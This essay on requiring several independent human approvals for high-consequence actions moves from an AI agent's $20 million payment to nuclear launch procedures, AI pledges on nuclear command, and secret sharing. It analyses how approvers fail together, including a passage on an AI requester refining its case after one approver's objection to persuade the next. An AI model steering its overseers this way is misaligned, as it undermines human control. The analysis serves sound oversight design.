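# Independent Human Approvals for High-Consequence AI Actions, and Whether the Approvers Are Really Independent

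## What several independent approvals are meant to prevent

A multiple-approval rule allows an action to go ahead only after more than one person has agreed to it. Banks call this the four-eyes principle, computer security specialists call it dual authorization, and armed forces call it the two-person rule. Organisations reserve it for actions that are hard to undo, such as transferring large sums of money, deleting important records or launching nuclear weapons. Software developers now also apply it to AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision by operating other software, such as email, databases or payment systems. Under the rule, an agent can prepare a high-consequence action but can't carry it out until more than one person has approved it.

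Suppose a manufacturing company uses an AI agent to handle its suppliers' invoices. The agent proposes to pay a machine-tool maker $20 million by a bank transfer that nobody can recall once sent. Company policy requires the accounts manager, the treasurer and the finance director to approve the payment in turn. The agent writes a one-page summary, attaches the invoice and the supplier's bank details, and sends the same file to all three.

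The agent here is the requester, the person or AI system that proposes the action and asks for approval. The three employees are approvers, and each decision the policy requires from them before the payment can go ahead is an approval layer. The treasurer makes a false approval if she approves a forged invoice, and a false refusal if she rejects a genuine one. A false refusal can also do harm, since the machine tools may arrive late or not at all. A joint failure happens when enough approvers make a false approval for the bad action to go ahead.

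*Set up two-party approvals*, a documentation page from the payment company Stripe, describes how its software interrupts a sensitive action, such as a refund or a change of bank account, and creates a request for a designated reviewer to approve or deny. If the reviewer denies it, nothing changes. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026), a proposed design for controlling AI agents inside companies, adapts this process so that an agent can start an operation but needs the organisation's authority to have it carried out. Its examples include high-value transactions and restarting a safety-critical industrial process. If nobody answers the request in time, the software ends the action or holds it.

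### Mistakes, insiders and persuaders

A bad payment request exposes the company to at least three risks, and a second signature does not protect equally well against all of them.

One purpose of requiring several approvals is to catch honest mistakes, such as an agent misreading a $2 million invoice as one for $20 million. The Missouri Office of Administration's *Separation of Duties*, guidance for state agencies, says a benefit of a second operator is that they will often catch mistakes the first made or missed. This is a plausible expectation, not a measured result. It holds only if the second person compares the amount in the request with the invoice, and people who work with automated systems are prone to automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice without checking it against other information. Still, nobody is trying to hide an honest mistake, so an approver who checks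 the invoice has a fair chance of finding it.

A second signature is strongest against a malicious insider, because the colleague who gives it does not have to be especially shrewd, only honest and unwilling to sign blindly. Suppose that the treasurer wants to send the $20 million to his own account. Nothing stops him if he can release payments alone, but if he needs two colleagues to approve the payment, he has to recruit them both and risks exposure each time he approaches one. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls*, a catalogue of safeguards from the US standards institute, gives insider risk as its only reason for dual authorization. Its main caution is about collusion, which it suggests reducing by rotating the duty among staff. It also warns organisations to consider the delay when public or environmental safety demands an immediate response.

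An insider who cannot recruit his colleagues can still lie to them. Approvers can be persuaded to approve a request they should refuse, and this is the danger that matters most when the requester is an AI system. The persuader might be a fraudster, an employee with a good story, or the AI agent itself. The agent need not have any ill intent. It may have accepted a fraudster's letter as genuine and written a fluent, well-organised but mistaken case for paying.

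Citigroup tells its business customers that dual approval protects them here too, because a fraudster may trick one person by email, phone or text message, but a second person then reviews the transaction. The bank is promoting its own product, but its argument has some force for a telephone scam, where the fraudster talks to one clerk and the second reviewer never hears the call. It has much less force in the company's case, because all three approvers read a file that the requester wrote. The requester, unlike a misplaced digit, can also learn from resistance. If the treasurer asks an awkward question, the agent can answer her, improve the summary and send the better version to the finance director.

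### The multiplication rule

The usual argument for several approvers is a piece of arithmetic. Suppose that each of the three approvers wrongly approves one bad request in ten. If their errors are statistically independent, meaning that one approver's error makes another's neither more nor less likely, then the chance that all three approve the same bad request is

1/10 × 1/10 × 1/10 = 1/1000.

If *n* approvers make errors independently and each approves a bad request with probability *p*, they all approve it with probability *p*ⁿ. When *p* is 10%, each additional approver makes a joint failure ten times less likely and requires one more person's time.

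One in ten is a reasonable number to start from, although it comes from industrial safety. The British Health and Safety Executive (HSE) gives it as the typical assumed chance that an operator in a well-designed plant fails to take the correct action when a safety function requires it. One in a hundred may be achievable with exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training. A 2016 slide deck from HSE's Health and Safety Laboratory reports a similar limit in an international standard, under which a plant's basic control system, including operators' actions, can be credited with reducing risk by a factor of less than ten as a layer of protection. These figures don't measure how well approvers perform, because a plant operator responding to an alarm is doing a different job from a treasurer reading a payment file.

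The calculation above assumes a unanimity rule, under which the payment goes ahead only if every approver agrees. The company could instead choose a k-of-n rule, which requires at least *k* of *n* approvers to agree. Li and Hai (2026) explain in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* that unanimity reduces false approvals but increases refusals of good proposals, while permissive rules do the reverse. The table shows this tradeoff for the three approvers, assuming that their errors are independent and that each also wrongly refuses one good request in twenty.

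| Rule | Bad requests that go ahead, per 1,000 | Good requests that fail, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| All three must approve | 1 | 143 |
| Any two must approve | 28 | 7 |
| Any one must approve | 271 | Fewer than 1 |

Requiring every approver to agree blocks about one good payment in seven. A company will accept that for a $20 million transfer it cannot reverse, but probably not for office supplies.

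Competent approvers should usually agree, since all of them should approve genuine invoices and refuse forged ones, so their decisions are not independent overall. *Independent Opinions?* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2013) makes this point about jurors. A competent juror's vote to convict is evidence that the defendant is guilty, which makes a second competent juror's vote to convict more likely. Multiplying the approvers' error rates requires their decisions to be independent only once it is given whether the request is good or bad. If the treasurer's false approval of a bad request makes the finance director's false approval more likely, the true rate of joint failure is higher than one in a thousand, and it could be as high as one in ten if the approvers always made the same mistakes.

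Engineers who rely on this kind of multiplication place conditions on it. Chemical engineers use layer-of-protection analysis to estimate the risk of an accident to the nearest power of ten. According to *LOPA and Human Reliability*, published by the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, a safeguard counts as a layer only if it is independent of the other layers and of the event that starts the accident, and if its owner maintains it and validates its failure rate. Some companies give no credit to a layer that consists of a person, partly because human error is hard to estimate.

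In the payment example, the starting event is the AI agent's bad request, so the condition about the starting event applies to the agent itself. If the approvers rely on the agent's own summary, the flaw that produced the request also affects their check on it. By the chemical engineers' standard, three such approvals would not count as three layers, however conscientious the approvers were.

### Five meanings of "independent"

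People who call approvals independent may mean that the approvers are different people, use different sources of evidence, act through different channels, have different incentives, or make statistically unrelated errors. Only statistically unrelated errors justify multiplying the approvers' error rates to estimate the chance that they are all wrong. The other four are worth having, but a company could arrange all of them and its approvers could still fail together.

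Suppose a fraudster posing as the machine-tool maker emailed the company a month ago with new bank details. The agent accepted the email and updated the supplier's record. It now proposes to pay a genuine invoice into the fraudster's account.

Most written rules require the approvers to be different people. NIST's control, for example, requires two authorized individuals. This prevents the treasurer from signing three times, but it does not give the three approvers different evidence. The forged details are a shared cause, meaning something that can mislead several approvers at once. *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* (Dietrich and List, 2004) analyzes a parallel case in a courtroom. Suppose we know that a defendant is guilty and learn that ten jurors have voted to acquit. We would infer that the evidence is highly misleading, and so the eleventh juror will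 probably vote to acquit too. In the model, a larger jury interprets the evidence better but cannot improve it, so even a unanimous verdict can be wrong. As the jury grows, the chance of a correct majority approaches the chance that the evidence was not misleading.

The order of signing is also a problem, because the finance director decides last and may want no more reassurance than the two signatures above her own. The company could hide the earlier signatures to stop the approvers from influencing one another. That would give them what Dietrich and Spiekermann call causal independence, but not probabilistic independence, because people who don't influence each other will still err together if a common cause acts on each of them.

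The company might therefore require each approver to use a different evidence source, meaning a record or observation on which an approver can base a decision. Suppose the accounts manager checks the payment request, the treasurer checks the supplier database, and the finance director reads the correspondence. All three find the same account number, because the agent copied it from the forged email into the database and then from the database into the request. Calling the supplier on the number in the original signed contract would provide separate evidence, because the forged email could not have altered that contract. Approvers therefore need evidence with different origins, but they can't always tell where a record came from by reading it.

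Using different channels means that approvals reach the system by separate routes. Citigroup's customers, for example, can approve a transaction on an independent device. Similarly, UK and EU rules generally require payment providers to authenticate a customer who starts an electronic payment by two or more independent elements, as the law firm Freshfields (2026) explains. These elements come from the categories of knowledge (such as a password), possession (such as a phone) and inherence (such as a fingerprint). Such measures defeat a thief who has stolen one password or taken over one laptop. They establish who is approving but don't establish whether the approval is wise, so the treasurer could still be deceived into using her own fingerprint and phone to release $20 million to a fraudster.

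Different incentives make collusion harder. The accounts manager may want suppliers paid on time, while the finance director has to answer to the auditors, and the company could replace the treasurer with an outsider who has no stake in the purchase. The three are then less likely to all want the payment to go through. But the outsider still reads the forged bank details, and her lack of a stake doesn't help her detect the forgery.

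Even with all four arrangements in place, the approvers can make the same mistake. Some of the reasons have nothing to do with the file. The approvers may have learned the same list of warning signs at the same fraud training, or it may be the last afternoon of the quarter. Dietrich and Spiekermann give the example of sunny weather, which might incline every juror to see the good in a defendant. The file itself can also be the reason, since a forgery good enough to fool the treasurer is likely to fool the finance director. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) reach the same position on AI safeguards in general in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* They argue that the number of checks gives little assurance by itself, and that people have to investigate independence rather than infer it from a count. Their argument is conceptual and includes no data.

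An auditor can confirm in an afternoon that the three approvers are different people with separate devices and jobs, but finding out whether their errors are unrelated takes a long run of decisions on bad requests. To be 95 per cent confident that all three wrongly approve no more than one bad request in a thousand, the company would have to watch them handle about 3,000 bad requests without this happening once. Few companies will ever see that many attempts at a $20 million fraud, so the one-in-a-thousand figure is nearly always an assumption.

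### What the available evidence measures

Several kinds of evidence bear on whether approvals protect as intended, but they measure different things. Standards and product documentation show which dangers the designers had in mind. Mathematical models show what follows from a given error rate and degree of dependence between approvers, but someone has to supply both numbers.

Experiments can measure how often a single approver errs. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) reports a user study in which people reviewed actions that AI agents proposed. They approved fewer unsafe actions when the display organised the evidence around an action's consequences than when it showed a log of the same evidence, although the differences in approval rates remain uncertain at that sample size. How much approvers' errors depend on one another is a separate quantity, and few studies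 measure it directly. Li and Hai did so with 28 language models rather than people. Across 174,384 votes on questions with known answers, the models' errors often fell on the same questions.

Operating records can show whether approvers are paying attention. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes tracking how long approvals take and how often approvers edit or reject what the agent proposes. It also suggests inserting faulty test proposals, which the system blocks before they take effect. If approval has become a formality, the agent is in practice more autonomous than company policy states. Real incidents can show how a joint failure happened, but not how often such failures happen. That would require a count of the bad requests that someone refused, and organisations have little reason to publish the bad payments they refuse.

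## How nuclear forces divide the authority to launch

Nuclear forces use the most elaborate form of the two-person rule. The US Air Force's version, the two-person concept, is meant to stop any individual from launching a nuclear weapon alone, whether by accident or on purpose. Both people must know the task well enough to notice if the other does something incorrect or unauthorized, which is more than most companies require of a second signatory.

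The Air Force's Minuteman missiles are kept in silos on the Great Plains and can reach another continent in about half an hour. Two officers at a time staff each underground launch control centre. Five of these centres form a squadron and together control 50 missiles.

### A Minuteman launch, step by step

A launch begins when a higher command post sends a short coded message, which both officers receive and decode. This stops an officer from acting on an order he has invented or imagined, because his colleague has no matching message.

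The officers then open a safe with two locks. Each officer can open only one, so neither can get at the contents alone. The safe holds sealed authenticators, which are envelopes containing verification codes. The two locks keep either officer from reading the codes alone in advance, perhaps to forge an order that would convince the other.

Next, the officers compare the code in the message with the code in the sealed authenticator, and both must agree that the order is valid. This stops anyone who can transmit messages but doesn't have the right code, such as an outsider who has broken into the communications network or an officer elsewhere in the chain of command.

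To launch, two officers each put a key into a separate slot and turn the keys at the same moment. The slots are too far apart for one person to reach both, so an officer who stole his colleague's key, or killed him for it, could not turn both keys at once. The distance would not stop an officer with a gun from frightening his colleague into turning the second key.

The steps so far would not stop two officers who agreed to act together. The crew of a second launch centre therefore has to verify the order and turn its own keys as well, so the first crew cannot launch on its own. This directly addresses collusion, NIST's main caution about dual authorization, because the second crew has not spent the shift in the same room as the first.

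Four people in two places have now approved the launch, and a rogue officer would find it very hard to recruit the other three. But all four relied on the same message, and the codes will match for any genuine order, even one based on a mistake.

No American crew is known to have launched a missile without authority. That is weaker evidence that these barriers work than it seems, because nobody knows how many officers, if any, have tried.

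### Locks that open only with the order

A permissive action link is a device that prevents anyone from arming or launching a nuclear weapon until someone enters the right code. Only higher authority can supply the code, so the people who guard the weapon should not be able to use it on their own, even if two crews act together. American missile submarines apply the same idea by keeping some of their keys in safes whose combination nobody aboard knows until it arrives with the order. The captain and the executive officer must also agree that the order is valid, and a third officer, the weapons officer, must confirm the launch.

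Two worries led to these locks. One was that an American general might launch nuclear weapons on his own. General Horace Wade later recalled worrying that his superior, Thomas Power, who headed Strategic Air Command in the late 1950s and early 1960s, could do so under certain conditions. The other worry was that a host government or an invading army might seize the weapons the United States had stationed in allied countries. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered permissive action links for all American nuclear weapons in Europe.

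The earliest locks on nuclear weapons were simple combination locks. In one version, the code had five numbers, and two people each knew half the sequence, plus the middle number. The most recent type uses a 12-digit code and disables the weapon after a series of wrong attempts. Two people who share a code can unlock the weapon if they both agree, but if the code is held far away, the people at the site can't unlock it on their own even if they all agree.

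The military resisted the locks for years, partly because a lock that jammed in a crisis would leave the weapon useless. Political leaders want nuclear weapons that always work when the proper authority orders their use and never work otherwise, but most measures that serve one aim harm the other. The political scientist Peter Feaver called this the always/never dilemma in his 1992 book *Guarding the Guardians*. A lock that fails to open produces a false refusal, but if officers leave it open to avoid this, they make a false approval easier.

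Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer who became a scholar of nuclear command, said that Strategic Air Command set the unlocking code to eight zeros in every Minuteman launch centre because it feared that crews would not have the codes when they needed them. He said that crews had to confirm this setting as part of their launch checklists until 1977. If he was right, the locks were no barrier to an unauthorised launch for years. The Air Force later told a congressional committee that nobody had ever used a code of eight zeros to enable a Minuteman missile, which leaves open whether the locks were set to zeros but never used.

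The arrangement of launch centres handles the dilemma better. A launch requires any two of a squadron's five crews, and both members of each crew must take part. Suppose, for illustration, that each officer carries out a genuine order 95 per cent of the time and that their failures are independent. If a launch depended on four particular officers, it would fail nearly one time in five, since 0.95⁴ is about 0.81. When any two of the five crews are enough, it would fail about once in 2,400 times. An unauthorized launch would still need at least four officers in two places. This arrangement combines a unanimity rule within each crew with a k-of-n rule across crews. A company could copy it by letting any two of five trained pairs approve a payment.

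The assumption that launch centres are independent is weakest during an attack, the situation the system exists for, because a strike that destroys one centre may well destroy its neighbours. Published accounts of the Minuteman system describe a fallback for this. If only one centre sends the launch command, a timer starts, and the missiles launch when it runs out unless another centre cancels the command. The fallback therefore treats the absence of a cancellation as approval. *A Unified Policy Architecture* proposes the opposite default for AI agents, ending or holding any action that nobody has approved in time. Each default suits its purpose, because a retaliatory force must be able to launch after an attack, while a delayed AI action, such as a late payment, is usually just a nuisance.

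### Screening the people

All these barriers depend on most of the people involved being honest and of sound mind. The American armed forces try to ensure this through the Personnel Reliability Program, under which commanders review the background, health and conduct of everyone who works with nuclear weapons and continue to monitor them. In the 1970s and 1980s the program covered roughly 100,000 people at a time, and commanders removed several thousand of them each year for reasons such as drug use, drinking and psychological problems.

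Those removals show that the program was more than a formality, and that a few per cent of people who had passed the initial screening became unfit, or turned out to be unfit, every year. If that happened independently at a rate of 4 per cent, both members of a two-person crew would be unfit in about one in 600 pairings. But crew members share the same base, superiors and monotonous work. In 2014 the Air Force found that 92 officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, nearly half of its launch crew force, had cheated on proficiency tests or known about the cheating. That would be almost impossible if each officer had failed independently at such a rate. Many of them were affected by the same culture, in which officers felt they needed perfect scores.

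Screening also selects for people who are willing to carry out an order. This is necessary for the "always" half of Feaver's dilemma, but it has a drawback, which became clear in the case of Major Harold Hering.

### An authentic order need not be a wise one

In 1973, Hering, a decorated rescue pilot training as a Minuteman launch officer, asked how he could know that a launch order had come from a sane president. The Air Force removed him from training and later discharged him. It maintained that a launch officer did not need to know the answer.

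The Air Force's position was not absurd. If every crew had to satisfy itself that the president was sane, crews might refuse valid orders, and an enemy might come to count on that. Officers in a bunker also have no good evidence about the president's sanity. But Hering had found the limit of the design, which is that a crew can use the authenticator to check who sent the order, but not whether the president is ill, has misunderstood the situation or is acting on a false warning.

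In the United States, only the president has the authority to order the use of nuclear weapons. The president would normally confer first with senior military officers and advisers, if there were time, and would then use a personal code to prove his identity to the Pentagon's command centre. He does not need the agreement of the defense secretary, the vice president or Congress. When officials describe the defense secretary as part of the process, they usually mean that the secretary advises the president or helps confirm that the president gave the order.

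A Minuteman launch may require decisions from the president and four launch officers, but how many of these count as approval layers depends on the threat. The four officers are a serious barrier to a forged order. If the order is genuine but terrible, the president is the only layer, because the officers will approve anything authentic. Adding a third launch centre would make a forged order harder to carry out but would not change the danger of a terrible one.

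Military officers have a duty to refuse an illegal order, and some former commanders consider this an important check. At a Senate hearing in 2017, Robert Kehler, a former head of US Strategic Command, said that he would have declined to proceed if he had doubts about an order's legality. When a senator asked what would happen then, he said he didn't know exactly. The duty also doesn't protect against an order that is lawful but unwise. In 1974, during the last weeks of Richard Nixon's presidency, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger reportedly told commanders to check with him before carrying out any unusual order from the White House. This amounted to an extra approval layer, but it had no legal basis, and no one knows whether the commanders would have followed it.

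Presidents have also moved authority in the other direction through pre-delegation, which authorizes certain commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons if an attack has cut them off from the president or leaves no time to ask. President Eisenhower approved such instructions in the late 1950s, and Kennedy and Johnson kept versions of them. An enemy then gains less by killing the president, but more people can start a nuclear war. If ten commanders could each act alone, and each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing so wrongly during a crisis, the chance of at least one wrongful launch would be about one in a hundred. Pre-delegation in effect lets any one of several people approve a launch, which is the most permissive way to divide approval among them.

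Captains and their officers can also hold the authority to launch. In 1962, the officers aboard the Soviet submarine B-59 decided whether to fire a nuclear torpedo.

India gives the decision to launch to a group. Under the nuclear doctrine its government published in January 2003, only the Nuclear Command Authority's Political Council, which the prime minister chairs, can authorize the use of nuclear weapons. A separate Executive Council, chaired by the national security adviser, gives advice and carries out the Political Council's directives. India has also promised not to use nuclear weapons first, so its leaders have less reason to decide within minutes.

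India's arrangement shows that a nuclear-armed state can name a council as the deciding body without giving up deterrence, but it offers little evidence of how well a council would work. The government hasn't published the council's voting rule, so outsiders can't tell whether its members can block the prime minister or only advise him. The doctrine also provides for alternate chains of command, which may mean fewer approvers in a war.

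### Whether a second official should have to consent

Several American lawmakers and scholars want to limit the president's sole authority. The political scientist Richard Betts and the lawyer Matthew Waxman proposed in 2018 that, for any order to use nuclear weapons first, the defense secretary should have to certify that the order was genuine and the attorney general that it was legal. Bills in Congress would go further and forbid a first strike unless Congress had declared war.

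The United States screens and trains its launch officers, yet it does not trust any of them to turn a key alone. The case for requiring a second official's consent to a president's launch order is that a president, who undergoes no comparable screening, could be drunk, enraged or in the early stages of dementia. A sober official with the power to refuse would stop an order given for any of these reasons. There would usually be time to consult that official, at least before a first strike, because the president chooses when to launch it.

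The main argument against requiring a second official's approval is speed. A missile fired from a submarine near the American coast could arrive in ten or fifteen minutes, and detecting it and briefing the president would use up much of that time. The second official might be asleep, out of contact or dead. If enemies believed that a strike on Washington could prevent retaliation, the requirement might encourage them to attack. American allies that rely on the threat of first use might also trust it less. Defenders of sole authority also make the constitutional argument that voters elect the president as commander in chief but do not elect the defense secretary.

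Congress could address the objection about an unreachable official by letting any one of several officials give the second consent, as any two of five Minuteman crews can launch. But a longer list would also give a reckless president more people to ask, and he appoints most of them. He could also immediately dismiss a defense secretary who refused and install an acting secretary who would agree. The proposal would therefore need to specify who inherits the power to consent and whether the president can remove that person during a crisis.

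The case for requiring a second consent to a first strike is stronger than the case against it. The argument from speed mostly concerns retaliation, which a rule limited to first use would not affect. The objection about allies has some weight, but a threat that depends on one person acting without anyone's agreement is hardly more reassuring.

A second official would help less if the president were misinformed. Suppose a warning system wrongly reports 200 incoming missiles. The president and the defense secretary join the same conference call, see the same estimate of when the missiles will land and hear the same recommendation. Because they share the same evidence, the secretary will probably agree with the president. The false report would also make the strike look like retaliation, so a rule limited to first use would not apply. Protection against this kind of mistake depends on what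 happens before anyone asks the president for a decision.

### What governments have promised about AI

Several governments have promised to keep AI from taking over nuclear decisions. The promises are similarly worded, but some cover only the decision itself, while others also cover the information it is based on.

On 16 November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", as quoted in the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). The commitment is a political statement with no means of verification. It rules out a machine that launches by itself but does not mention the systems that detect an attack, estimate its size or recommend a response.

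A month later, the United States put a related commitment into its defense authorization act for 2025, the annual law that sets military policy. In *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, Congress declared a policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, whether by affecting how the weapons work, how messages from command authorities are validated, or the principle of "requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President". *FY2025 NDAA angles to enhance DOD's AI and quantum sciences capabilities* (Nextgov, 2024) linked the provision to the Lima agreement.

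These are close to the protections in a Minuteman launch centre. Under the policy, AI should not undermine the check on the authenticator, and a person should still have to turn the key. Both steps come after the president has decided. Congress welcomed AI at the earlier stages, finding in the same section that there were opportunities to strengthen early warning networks and make planning more efficient. It asked for particular care that AI tools not make the country's most important strategic assets easier to compromise. Encode, an advocacy group that helped to develop the provision, reads it the same way in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, saying that the policy allows AI in early warning while keeping human judgment over the use of nuclear weapons.

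France and Britain have used broader wording, which the General Assembly's resolution quotes: their policy is to keep human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions". The word "informing" matters because a missile warning informs the decision to launch. The Biden administration used nearly the same wording in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, a statement of American nuclear policy, so the later agreement with China covered less than the United States had already stated as its own policy. Even the broader wording leaves a government to decide which actions are critical and how much a person must do to count as involved.

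In its resolution of 1 December 2025, the General Assembly demanded human control and oversight over nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI. It also urged nuclear-armed states to publish policies stating that these systems will not "autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use. The Assembly came closer to addressing bad advice in the preamble, where it expressed concern that AI could distort the setting in which leaders decide and shorten their time to respond, and that flawed or misleading outputs could lead to catastrophe. The operative demand is broad enough to cover some of these concerns, but the Assembly did not define human control or name early-warning systems.

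General Assembly resolutions on such matters don't bind states, and six of the nine nuclear-armed states voted against this one: the United States, Russia, France, Britain, Israel and North Korea. The other three, China, India and Pakistan, did not vote against it. The vote was 118 in favour and 9 against, with 44 abstentions. France and Britain opposed the resolution even though it quoted their own policy with approval, so a vote against it doesn't show that a government wants machines to control its weapons.

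The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* describes the resolution as the General Assembly's first attempt to address AI in nuclear command. It also reports that the US delegation objected to a companion resolution on military AI, which it thought might lead towards centralized global control of a critical technology. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3*, an April 2026 commentary from the Indian think tank ORF, points to rivalry between states, uneven commitments and the divide between nuclear and non-nuclear countries as limits on what the nuclear command resolution can achieve.

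Diplomacy in 2026 did not close the gap. The five-yearly conference to review the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the main agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons, ended in May without consensus, as Jiji Press reported in *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026). At a December conference, the 75 parties to a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons called on nuclear-armed states to ensure human control, and explicitly included early-warning systems in their account of the risks from AI. But all nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference, according to WPXI's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*, so the clearest statement about early-warning systems came from countries without nuclear weapons.

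A government could therefore comply with the wording of the Lima promise and still let AI shape nearly everything the president knows when deciding whether to launch. Software could combine the sensor readings, judge that an attack was under way, rank the possible responses and write the briefing. The president would make the decision, and four officers would check the codes and turn their keys. If the software were wrong, the president would be relying on its mistaken account, like the three approvers who read the AI agent's file on the $20 million payment, but would have minutes to decide instead of days.

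Governments may still have reason to use AI in warning systems. Computers have processed warning data for decades because no person can interpret raw satellite and radar signals fast enough, and a better program might recognise a false alarm that an older one would miss. The more important question is whether AI removes a safeguard that warning systems already have. One such safeguard is that the United States looks for confirmation of an attack from two kinds of sensor that work on different physical principles. Satellites detect the heat of rocket engines, and ground radars detect objects in flight. Sunlight reflecting off clouds might fool a satellite's infrared sensor, but it would not show up on radar as a missile.

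The satellite and radar readings have separate origins, which gives them a kind of independence that the launch officers lack. Using one AI model to merge the readings into a single confidence score could remove that independence, even if the model were more accurate on average, because an error in the model would affect both. Officers could preserve the separation by having one team assess the satellite data and another the radar data, and by showing the president both assessments before any combined score. None of the commitments made so far requires this.

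## How computer security, payments and law require more than one approver

Computer scientists took the idea of a two-key lock partly from nuclear command. In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* listed eight principles for building secure computers. One was separation of privilege, which holds that a lock that needs two keys is more robust than a lock that needs one, because different people, organisations or programs can look after each key. The paper's examples were bank safe-deposit boxes and a defence system that fires a nuclear weapon only if two people give the correct command.

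Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that once a lock's two keys are held separately, "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust is sufficient" to defeat it. This claim is weakest for deception, because one forged letter may deceive both key holders.

Another of the eight principles addresses part of this problem. It is least common mechanism, under which designers should minimise the machinery that several users share and all depend on. Saltzer and Schroeder were thinking of shared software, where one mistake can harm every user, but approvers who read the same summary on the same screen also share a mechanism. A payment system that fully follows the principle of two keys can therefore still violate least common mechanism if its approvers rely on the same summary.

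### Dividing the work as well as the authority

In 1987 the computer scientist David Clark and the accountant David Wilson brought a related idea, separation of duty, from bookkeeping into computer security in their paper *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies*. Separation of duty divides a transaction into steps and gives each step to a different person. For a purchase, one employee authorises the order, another records the arrival of the goods, a third records the invoice, and a fourth authorises payment once the other steps are complete.

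Companies require more than one approver to keep their records consistent with real events, which a computer usually can't observe directly. An employee who controlled every step of a purchase could pay a fictitious supplier for goods that never arrived, and the books would still balance.

Separation of duty can therefore give people different evidence, which a second signature on the same file does not. The warehouse clerk who records the delivery has seen the crates, so she would stop a payment for machine tools that never came. But she would not stop the fraud that began with the forged email, because she would not see the false bank details in her job. The company would have to make someone responsible for confirming the account with the supplier.

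Clark and Wilson accepted that separation of duty fails if employees conspire. They suggested choosing the people for each operation at random, so that conspirators could succeed only if they were chosen for the same operation.

Selecting approvers at random, like the rotation of duties that NIST suggests, can break up a dishonest partnership but doesn't prevent a misleading request from deceiving the approvers. NIST's dual authorization control lets each organisation specify which commands or actions need two people. NIST's catalogue links this control to those on backups and on wiping storage media, where a mistake may be impossible to undo. For deleting backups, the catalogue adds that both people should have the expertise to judge whether the deletion follows the organisation's policies.

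Organisations have considerable freedom not to use dual authorization. None of NIST's baselines, the starting sets of controls for low-, moderate- and high-impact systems, includes it. The update that NIST finalised in August 2025 changed neither the control nor the baselines, according to NIST's *Public Comments on SP 800-53 Controls*.

A company that adopts the control must also protect the list of approvers, because anyone who can edit it could add an accomplice or a second account of their own. Another NIST control, on separation of duties (reproduced in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-5*), therefore keeps the staff who administer access apart from those who administer audits. The equivalent precaution for an AI agent is to give it no power over the approver list or the record of approvals.

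### How two of three key holders can share a secret

Computers can enforce a k-of-n rule either with a list of names or with mathematics. Suppose the company protects its largest payments with a secret number. It wants any two of its three approvers to be able to recover the number, but one alone to learn nothing about it. Adi Shamir showed how to do this in his 1979 paper *How to Share a Secret*.

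His method relies on the fact that two points determine a straight line, while many different lines pass through any single point. Suppose the secret is 7. A computer picks a random slope, say 5, and forms the line *y* = 7 + 5*x*, so that the secret is the value of *y* when *x* is 0. It does all the arithmetic in remainders after dividing by a prime number, here 11, and gives each approver one point on the line:

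| Approver | *x* | 7 + 5*x* | Remainder, which is the approver's piece |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts manager | 1 | 12 | 1 |
| Treasurer | 2 | 17 | 6 |
| Finance director | 3 | 22 | 0 |

If the accounts manager and the treasurer combine their pieces, *y* rises from 1 to 6 as *x* rises from 1 to 2, so the slope is 5. Stepping back to *x* = 0 gives 1 − 5 = −4, which is equivalent to 7 modulo 11. The secret is therefore 7, and they have recovered it without the finance director's piece.

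The accounts manager alone knows only that the line passes through the point (1, 1). A secret of 0 would require a slope of 1, and a secret of 2 would require a slope of 10. Each of the 11 possible secrets fits exactly one slope, and the computer chose the slope at random, so all 11 remain equally likely. In Shamir's general version, *k* pieces recover the secret and *k* − 1 pieces reveal "absolutely no information" about it. The line becomes a parabola when *k* is 3, and a more complicated curve when *k* is larger. Real systems use far larger numbers. A faster computer would not help someone with only one piece, because that piece doesn't contain the answer.

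Such a threshold scheme protects against both loss and misuse of a key. If each piece had a 5 per cent chance of being lost and a 1 per cent chance of being stolen, independently of the others, the company would have about a 1 in 138 chance of losing access, and a thief would have about a 1 in 3,400 chance of collecting enough pieces. A single key with the same risks would have a 1 in 20 chance of being lost and a 1 in 100 chance of being stolen. The improvement is smaller if all three approvers keep their pieces in the same office safe.

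Shamir's example was a company that signs its cheques digitally. Giving every executive a copy of the signing key would be convenient but would make misuse easy. Requiring all the executives to cooperate on each cheque would be safe but inconvenient. He proposed that each executive carry a magnetic card holding one piece of the key and that the signing device accept any three cards, so that a dishonest executive would need two accomplices to forge a signature.

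The device has to rebuild the whole key briefly, and anyone who had tampered with the device could copy the key then. Later designs, known as threshold signatures, avoid this by letting each holder compute part of a signature from their own piece, so the complete key never exists in one place.

### What a valid signature proves

A valid threshold signature proves that enough pieces of the key were used to sign. It often doesn't show which ones, so a company that wants to know who approved a payment needs separate signatures or a reliable log. Even a separate signature identifies only a key, and the company can attribute it to a particular person only if it issued and guarded its keys carefully.

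A signature also doesn't show that the treasurer understood the request. *What proof of human presence must mean*, a 2026 opinion article by Gervais, the founder of a technology company, separates several claims that approval software tends to treat as one. A touch on a security device shows that somebody was there, and a fingerprint match is evidence of whose finger it was, but neither establishes that the person meant to approve this particular action. Gervais adds that even a well-designed process can't prove that the person understood the decision, was free from coercion or chose wisely.

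Shamir's proof concerns secrecy and doesn't show that key holders judge independently. It holds whether two key holders each thought carefully on their own or one told the other what to sign. Thieves have deceived key holders and emptied cryptocurrency accounts that required several signatures.

### Tying an approval to one action

A genuine approval can also authorise the wrong thing. If the treasurer approves a payment with a one-time code that proves only that she has her phone, a thief who controls the payment software could show her one payee and use her code to pay another.

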